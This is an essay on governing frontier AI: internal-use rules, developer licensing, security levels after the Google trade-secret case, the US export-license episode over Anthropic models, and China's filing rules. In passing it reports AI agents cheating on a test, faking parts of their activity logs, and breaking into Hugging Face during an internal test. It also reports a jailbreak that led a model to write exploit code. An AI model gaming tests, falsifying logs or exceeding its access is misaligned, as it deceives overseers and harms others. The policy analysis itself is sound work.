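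More reporting also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power to internal research, its rivals may speed up their own research. Details of the company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. They recommend publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. Arnold and Llerena add that requiring companies to report risk assessments, but not to conduct them, would discourage companies from looking for dangers.

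### Apollo Research's proposals

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, had published a plan for governing internal use more than a year before the incident. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. Later American bills made that reading harder to support by defining deployment as giving outsiders access.

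The plan is addressed to companies, not legislators. It borrows from industries that handle dangerous things before selling them, such as makers of new pesticides and laboratories that work with toxins. Before using a highly advanced model internally, a company would test whether the model schemes (covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend) and whether the company could control it if it did. The company would also document the model and share the documentation with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

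The remaining proposals concern the company as a whole. The company would decide which employees may use its most advanced models and for what purposes. A board would oversee these decisions, and a separate team would monitor whether people and models followed them. The company would also prepare emergency plans with the government.

A test for scheming might not have caught the problem at OpenAI. The company found that its agents were mainly trying to cheat on a difficult test, which doesn't require a hidden long-term goal. But they were covert at times. According to Mission Local, an independent report from the research nonprofit METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The proposals for a board and a monitoring team address what went wrong more directly, because they would make particular people responsible for noticing and acting on warnings. A government could make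 those proposals conditions of a developer's license, while the tests and documents would suit a requirement that models be approved before internal use.

### Where regulation of research should begin

One objection is that regulating internal use means regulating research, because developing a frontier model consists largely of experiments. The rule could also make AI less safe. OpenAI ran its hacking test partly to find out which safeguards its models would need, and a long wait for permission would discourage companies from running such tests. Kwon and Casper concede that there is no clean boundary between research and use, because a model that helps build its successor is doing research and useful work at the same time. The EU already faces a version of this problem. MLex (2026) describes a debate over how the AI Act's exemption for research and testing applies when a model escapes a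 test and affects real systems.

The objection is strong against requiring approval for every experiment, but much weaker against safety rules for how companies conduct experiments. Governments already impose such rules on biologists and nuclear engineers. Even OpenAI now wants California to strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout model development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's support doesn't prove such rules would be cheap, since it can afford them more easily than a small competitor can.

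A rule could define the models it covers by their task. Charnock and colleagues would cover models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems on which the company develops and runs its models. This would usefully include a public model that does sensitive work inside the company. But Internal Model 1 was being tested, not used to run the test, so the definition probably wouldn't have covered it.

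For Delaney and colleagues, a model is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any of the developer's public systems, perhaps because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Fixing a bug or adding a single tool doesn't count. The developer must report within 14 days if a new model undermines its previous argument for safety, and every three months otherwise. Internal Model 1 would easily have met the risk test because OpenAI described it as more capable than Sol and was running it with reduced safeguards. But 14 days is too long to wait for a report when agents can break into another company in less than a week.

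Kwon and Casper also consider limiting how much computing power a model may use internally before its developer must comply. Officials could check compute use more easily than a company's description of its work, but a model can do harm without using much compute.

OpenAI's new rules suggest a better way to decide which work to regulate. The company now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during training or testing, whether or not anyone calls the activity research. A legislature could likewise let companies choose their experiments but require containment and monitoring for any highly capable model that can run code or reach a network. Work on weaker models, and on models without tools, would be exempt.

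Licensing the developer suits this rule because one license can cover every model the company makes, including an experimental version that exists for a week. Officials could reserve separate approval for a few decisions that greatly increase the risk, such as letting a model run the training of its successor with little human review. The developer would still have to judge a new model's capabilities before testing is finished, so the law could presume that the model is at least as capable as the one it came from until tests show otherwise.

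## The Google trade-secret case: security and insiders

Employees can put a developer's technology at risk even when its models behave well. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. Between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). In June 2022 a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about the job offer or Zhisuan.

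The indictment sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories, none of which includes model weights. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds from those chips and from chips it buys, the software that divides work among thousands of them, and a custom card that moves data across the network. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

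Anyone who received these files would still have had to build the machines and train a model on them, but the files would have been useful for every model trained that way. Google uses the chips for its own Gemini models and rents them to other companies, which train their own. The secrets therefore aren't tied to any one model, much like the stolen training algorithm that Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined.

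### How Google found out

In early December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. On December 8, he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies but didn't mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on December 26.

Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first made more than 19 months earlier. Security footage showed that a colleague had helped him appear to be at his American office while he was in China.

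Google wasn't careless by ordinary standards. The US Department of Justice describes a system that logged file transfers, analysts who looked for suspicious logins, and rules that gave only certain employees, including Ding, access to the secrets. But prosecutors had a reason to describe the safeguards favorably, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

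In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By October he was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI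 trade-secret theft*).

The prosecution dealt only with the thief. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that Google was not charged, and it's hard to see what the charge would have been, since a company that loses its own secrets is normally the victim. But if the secrets could help someone build dangerous models, the public is also a victim, and a company that considers only its own losses may spend too little on security. This is the main reason for a government to set security duties.

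### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scheme for setting such duties comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded national governments, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

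Weights are easier to protect than most secrets because they are files, and a company can decide where the files may go. From level 2 upward, the 2024 scheme keeps weights on servers and off laptops. Secrets like the ones Ding took are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some important ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

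| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing only with teams that need the information, and exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Formal classification of documents, screening of new staff and monitoring for unusual behavior |
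| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated networks, checks on where hardware came from and strict travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physically isolated facilities, government-style staff vetting and no remote work |

Access limits reduce the number of people and machines that hold a secret. Vetting makes it less likely that one of those people will steal it, and monitoring may catch a thief whom vetting missed. Hardware matters more at the higher levels, where a company cannot assume that ordinary equipment is trustworthy and has to verify its supply chain.

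Stolen know-how also does different damage from stolen weights. A thief can use weights at once, whereas a training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers. But a rival who has these can apply the method to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who obtained a few years of such improvements could save a great deal of computing power.

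Level 3 should usually stop thefts like Ding's, and Google already had some of the monitoring that level 3 calls for. A company could therefore satisfy a rule that merely listed protections and still fail to notice a thief for a year and a half. Officials would learn more by testing whether the company's staff respond to a suspicious transfer than by confirming that software logs it.

It is hard to say what level the leading developers have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most of them might already be taking the measures for the lower levels, but they relied on 20 experts and a literature review and did not inspect companies. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turned the top level into a standard for AI data centers, which gives companies a target but does not establish how close any of them is. A licensing authority with a right to inspect could find out, whereas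 California's law mostly relies on large developers to describe their own protections.

### Security as a condition of approval

A government that approves frontier models one by one could attach security conditions to each approval. It could require the developer to keep Model A's weights on servers that meet security level 3, limit the number of staff who can copy them, and log every attempt to do so. These conditions are clear because they apply to a particular set of files. The government could also require a higher security level for more dangerous models, such as one that can design pathogens.

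The first difficulty is that Model A shares its servers. The same cluster may hold five other models, and one layer of software, of the kind Ding worked on, may manage them all. A weakness in that software would expose everything on the cluster, so officials can't judge the security of Model A without examining the whole cluster.

Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as capable as the finished model, and so worth stealing. Approval at release comes too late to protect these copies, and an abandoned model never reaches that stage. Approval before training would cover the checkpoints from that run, but not separate secrets such as chip designs.

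Staff are even harder to divide by model. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the models and applications they supported. If an engineer works on three models in a year, it makes little sense to vet them three times, or to stop watching for suspicious behavior when one of the models is withdrawn.

Ding uploaded files periodically for almost a year. A security review at a model's release would have examined Google's safeguards over only a few weeks. Those safeguards looked good on paper, so officials would probably have approved the model while the theft continued.

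A firm license might not have stopped Ding either, since he had legitimate access and was willing to lie, but it could have limited the damage. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. That was after the interview on December 8. If a license had required Google to search an employee's full transfer history as soon as it confirmed one unauthorized upload, investigators might have found the earlier files before he downloaded them. The license could also have required Google to tell the government about the first upload within a day or two, without proof of whom Ding meant to benefit.

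### When the condition covers the whole facility

A defender of model approval could answer that the authority only needs to write broader conditions. It could refuse to approve Model A unless the company keeps its entire data center, its research code and its staff vetting at level 3 for as long as the model is in use. Model approval doesn't rule out such conditions, and the EU's AI Act has a security duty that covers a model's physical infrastructure as well as the model itself.

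The broader condition would cover most of what Ding took. But the company may later apply for approval of Model B, which will run in the same data center. If the authority requires level 4 for Model B, the shared parts of the data center must meet level 4 too, whatever Model A's approval requires. After a few more models, the company would have several approvals regulating the same building and the same people, and the strictest one would determine the security it needs.

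Withdrawing a model's approval is also a poor penalty for weak company security. If an engineer steals a chip design, the company may have broken its conditions for Model A even though the theft had nothing to do with that model. The authority can withdraw approval, but that would punish Model A's customers and do nothing to protect the design. It would do better to order the company to fix its security, or fine it until it does. A rule enforced this way governs the company's conduct as a whole, so it is a duty on the company even if the statute calls it a condition of approval.

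The name still affects when the company is bound. A condition of approval begins when the company seeks approval and may end when it withdraws its last approved model. A firm license takes effect the day the company meets the licensing trigger, even if it never releases a model.

A license also gives the company time to prepare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the isolated facilities and vetted staff needed for the highest level can take years to arrange and may require government help. A developer that first learned of such a condition when it applied to release a model could not meet it in time. The authority would have to hold the model back for years or waive the condition, and a waiver seems more likely. Under a license, the authority could require level 3 now and set a date for level 4.

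Model approval can help here, because companies shouldn't protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it expects attackers to want the weights more. The higher levels would affect researchers every day, with limits on travel, remote work and conversations with colleagues. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security would be costly but disagreed about when it was worth the cost. A sensible law would put the common duties in the firm license and use tests of each model to decide whether its weights need more protection.

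### Weights that other companies hold

A firm license also has a gap, because developers sometimes keep their weights on other companies' servers. The US Department of Justice mentions that Google rents part of its AI data centers to companies that train and run their own models there. These companies depend on Google's security as well as their own. Google would probably need a license anyway because it develops frontier models, but a cloud company that only rents out servers might not, even if it held the weights of several frontier models.

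Customers can hold weights too. The 2024 RAND scheme includes a category for "on-premises deployment", in which the model runs on a customer's own machines, as a bank or a defense ministry might prefer. Contractors are a risk for know-how in particular, because each additional person who works with a technique could leak it. Any of these outsiders could hold weights or know-how while spending too little on AI research to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger.

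The authority can regulate hosts indirectly by forbidding a licensed developer to place weights with any host below a given security level, and by requiring contracts that let the developer inspect the host and take its weights back. This would probably work well with large cloud companies, which want the business. But if a host breaks its contract, the authority can penalize only the developer, which may have done nothing wrong. Smith's proposal for a separate data-center license would give officials direct power over hosts, though not over a customer that runs one model in its own server room.

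For these outsiders, a rule based on the model works better than one based on the developer. The law could make anyone who holds the unpublished weights of a covered model protect them at the level that model requires. An approval could also list who may hold copies, and for a very dangerous model it could rule out copies on customers' machines. The developer would have to keep an up-to-date register of every copy, which is feasible for large files on a limited number of servers.

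A register wouldn't protect know-how. A contractor who has learned a valuable training method takes it to the next job, so the only protection is to be careful about who learns it.

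## The US license requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed a license requirement on two named AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For 18 days Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission before it could let any foreign national use either one. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

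### From the executive order to the withdrawal

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

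The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section that creates the framework, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore require a license under export law without violating the order, although a developer who had read the disclaimer would probably not have expected it to.

Anthropic released both models on June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

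On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to apply for a license before exporting either model or giving a foreign national access to it, even if that person was an Anthropic employee in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone.

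On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. These trusted partners were US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The list gave the government a say in who used the model, which simply approving or rejecting the model would not have done. Fable 5 still required a license for the next four days, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic needed one to use Fable 5 but not to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

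Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### Is remote access an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. It takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation would normally require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was new in that it covered every foreign national.

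Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation would fit a ban on access from China much better than a ban on access for Canadian civilians. In a letter from Representative Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's required steps for consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

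Commerce also had to treat access to a model as an export. For foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague has legally exported them to China. The rule doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign nationals.

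The dispute is mostly about what counts as a "release". A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, according to Commerce in 2016, potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce also said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

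Commerce has two plausible replies. The first is that a rival with access can distill the model, so access may transfer some of the technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes the compiled form of ordinary software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The second is that the model's answers could themselves be exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. This is the better argument, but it supports blocking dangerous answers, and it extends to blocking all access only if the company's safeguards can't reliably stop those answers. Lutnick's letter controlled the models rather than their answers.

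Rozenshtein considers the model weights the clearest case of controlled technology. Customers never receive them, but some of the company's engineers work with them directly. Commerce's legal claim was therefore strongest for a few foreign employees and weakest for the customers who lost access.

No court has settled the question, and Commerce could use the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

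### What the license requirement reached

The letter made both models unavailable to users within hours without closing the company. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running without restrictions, according to Oninvest's *The Anthropic case* (2026). A government that could only suspend a company's license would have had to choose between stopping all of Anthropic's work and leaving Fable 5 online.

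It is less clear whether the shutdown removed a danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account Rozenshtein summarizes, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Officials had some reason to hurry, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a worse jailbreak could have made them available to anyone. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it blocks more harmless requests too.

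On the jailbreak, the public evidence favors Anthropic. The company found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. It also reports that researchers at Commerce's testing center called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, but the government has published none of its own. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, according to Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Keeping one company's model off the market for more than two weeks, while its rivals offered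 the ability that had caused the alarm, is harder to defend than a pause of a few days to test the safeguards would have been.

The requirement also covered use inside Anthropic, which approval at release would not. But it restricted people by nationality rather than by what they were doing. An American employee could still use Mythos 5 for any purpose, including work on its successor, while a British colleague could not use it to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

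The license requirement did not cover other risks inside the company. Anthropic would have needed a license to send the weights abroad, but the letter set no standard for protecting them from theft. It also did not require Anthropic to monitor its experiments, vet its staff or test its other models. Because the letter named two specific models, lawyers could have argued about whether a retrained and renamed Mythos 5 was a new model that the requirement didn't cover.

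### What Anthropic promised

The government obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as repairs to Fable 5. In the June 26 letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", the two models already subject to the license requirement. By June 30 the commitment to work on protocols and standards had expanded to current and future releases, according to Spencer Fane's account of the withdrawal letter. Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

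Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement that day:

- When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, designated officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards, so they can test both before broad release.
- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
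- It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Early access will apply to one model at a time, but the other promises bind the company whichever models it offers. Commerce used a control on two models to obtain some of the duties that a firm license might impose. It doesn't deserve credit for all of them, since Anthropic says the list partly reflects nearly two years of earlier cooperation with the government.

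Anthropic's promises to the government also have gaps. Officials get early access before a broad release, so they may never get access to a model that Anthropic only uses internally. The promise to address security risks could include protecting weights, but neither side has published terms confirming that it does. The promises also bind only Anthropic, not competitors with equally capable models.

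Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal. The penalty is also poorly suited to the commitments. If Anthropic hid a dangerous flaw in a future model, Commerce could again cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which might be obsolete by then. It could instead send a letter about the new model, but only if it had learned of the flaw.

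### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says officials requested the limited release after seeing the company's plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best path to a broad release within weeks, but it objected to making such a process the long-term default. The administration cleared the models for a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

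The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute, though it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but Anthropic had refused a request two weeks earlier and then had to take its two newest models offline for every customer. A company deciding whether to cooperate would probably have seen little difference between the request and an order.

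This informal approval had the usual limits of approval at release. Officials had negotiated over which customers could use Sol, but about two days after the administration cleared GPT-5.6, agents running partly on Sol began breaking into Hugging Face during the developer's internal test.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework excludes open models. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, so the review would probably miss much of what happens during development. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Axios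 doesn't specify whose employees. If the limits apply to the developer's staff, the framework would restrict internal use for a month. But the limits may only be meant to stop government testers from leaking a company's secrets.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also secret, which leaves smaller developers unsure whether the rules apply to them. Developers could train their models to pass if they knew the test questions, which is a good reason to hide the questions but not to hide who must submit a model, how long a decision takes or how to contest it.

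Five senators asked for answers to such questions on August 3 in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They accept that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but they worry that customers who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable will choose Chinese ones. They want Congress to write the rules, and some members have since introduced bills that would write such a power into law. Days before the June 12 letter, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. But he also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which the June 12 letter did not provide.

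### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had already acted against Anthropic as a company. Anthropic's terms for national security customers barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny recounts in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work either.

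The order covers Anthropic's products in general, so, like a rule about the firm, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an updated Claude is a new model. But only the buyers, Pentagon staff and contractors, have to obey it. Anthropic can still develop any model and sell it to everyone else, and the ban does not require it to secure its weights or supervise its research. The dispute was over the limits Anthropic had placed on the military's use of Claude, so a safer development process would not have ended it.

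Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found ample support for the Department's view that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk.

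Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

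## China's filing rules and the companies that build on a model

The US government kept companies from using Fable 5 by acting against their supplier, Anthropic. China directly regulates companies that build on someone else's model. A Chinese firm that builds a public chatbot this way has duties to the state even if it has never trained a model.

The main regulation, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect in August 2023. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the mainland public a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. It has no threshold for compute, spending or capability. A company also counts as a provider if it offers its service through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's model.

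Providers are legally responsible, as producers, for what their services generate. They must prevent content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and when illegal content appears they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a provider discovers that a user is breaking the law, it must take measures such as warning or suspending the user, keep the records and report the user. Most of these duties have little to do with biological weapons or models that escape control, but regulators could use the same methods to make deployers guard against those dangers.

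### A filing that officials can refuse

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. The Interim Measures don't define the phrase. For algorithms that recommend videos or news, filing is mostly paperwork, since a company can submit the documents up to ten working days after launch. Generative AI faces a much closer review, according to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

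Filing is a form of approval in practice, because officials can refuse it. The company obtains a form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It tests its own service and writes a safety assessment report, which it submits with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service, and a company that fails may have to adjust the model before it tries again. The national office then reviews the application itself and either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

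However, they approve a service rather than a model in the abstract. The process also regulates the company itself to a small extent, because a company must pass a check of its own details before it can file an algorithm, and must describe how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety.

Since November 2025, a national standard has set out what the assessment should cover. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern violations of socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, and the others include copyright infringement, defamation and inaccurate answers in services such as medical information. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must contain none of these risks.

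The standard's suggested method uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which the provider updates every month. The bank should have at least 50 questions on each type of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 on each other type. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The questions it must answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive topic.

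A 90 percent pass rate may be good enough for defamation, but it would be far too low for instructions that help someone make a pathogen. The list of 31 doesn't name biological weapons, malware or models that deceive people. The standard's security rules are also thin compared with RAND's levels. It requires providers to separate the systems that train a model from those that serve users, and to check models for backdoors, but its main requirements don't include vetting research staff to prevent theft. CSET adds that it is unclear how far China can enforce the more stringent measures, because competition is fierce and companies update their models quickly.

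### The lighter route for deployers

An application that directly calls a filed model, such as through an API, can register with a local office instead of filing. The Guangzhou guide exempts it from submitting a safety assessment report. The application must show its users the model's name and its filing or registration number, which lets an official or a customer trace a problem back to the model's supplier.

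By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the latest official counts in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds.

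The lighter route makes sense if most of the danger comes from what the model writes, because officials have already tested that, but it makes less sense for an application that gives the model new tools. A filed model that writes harmless answers in a chat window might do damage once a deployer connects it to a payment system, and the deployer doesn't have to submit a safety assessment of the combined system.

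Updates also get little official attention. In September and October, 133 new services completed filing, but only one existing service changed its filing details. Developers update their models far more often than that, so officials probably don't review most of the changes. The standard requires providers to repeat their own assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define "important".

### Research, fine-tuned versions and foreign models

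The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. They would therefore not cover a Chinese counterpart of Internal Model 1, however capable, or a bank's AI assistant for its own staff. Other Chinese laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, could still apply.

The exemption is narrower than it looks. Soon after the Interim Measures took effect, the law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023) warned that a trial version with many users might count as a public service. It said a supplier that sells only to businesses might also be covered if a customer used the product to deal with the public, for example as a customer service bot. Han Kun also thought a company could become a provider merely by calling or repackaging somebody else's model.

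Neither the Interim Measures nor the regulator's notice specifies whether a fine-tuned version of a filed model needs its own filing. Suppose a software company downloads a filed model's weights, fine-tunes them on medical records and runs the result on its own servers. Registration is for applications that directly call a filed model, but this company is running a modified model that officials have never tested. The rules on training data also cover later training, which the Interim Measures call "optimization training", so the company would take on some of a developer's duties. This suggests that it needs a full filing.

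The argument is weaker if the supplier does the fine-tuning, keeps the new version on its own servers and gives the customer access through an API. SB 1047 would have settled such cases with fixed thresholds. The Chinese texts leave more to the officials who handle the application. This lets them consider what the fine-tuning was for, but it makes it hard for a company to plan, although the Guangzhou guide gives a telephone number for questions.

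If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) required anyone who built a service on a third party's foundation model to choose a filed one. The corresponding requirements in the 2025 standard omit that sentence. But a Chinese company that uses an unfiled foreign model still can't take the registration route, and in a full filing it may have to answer for training data it has never seen.

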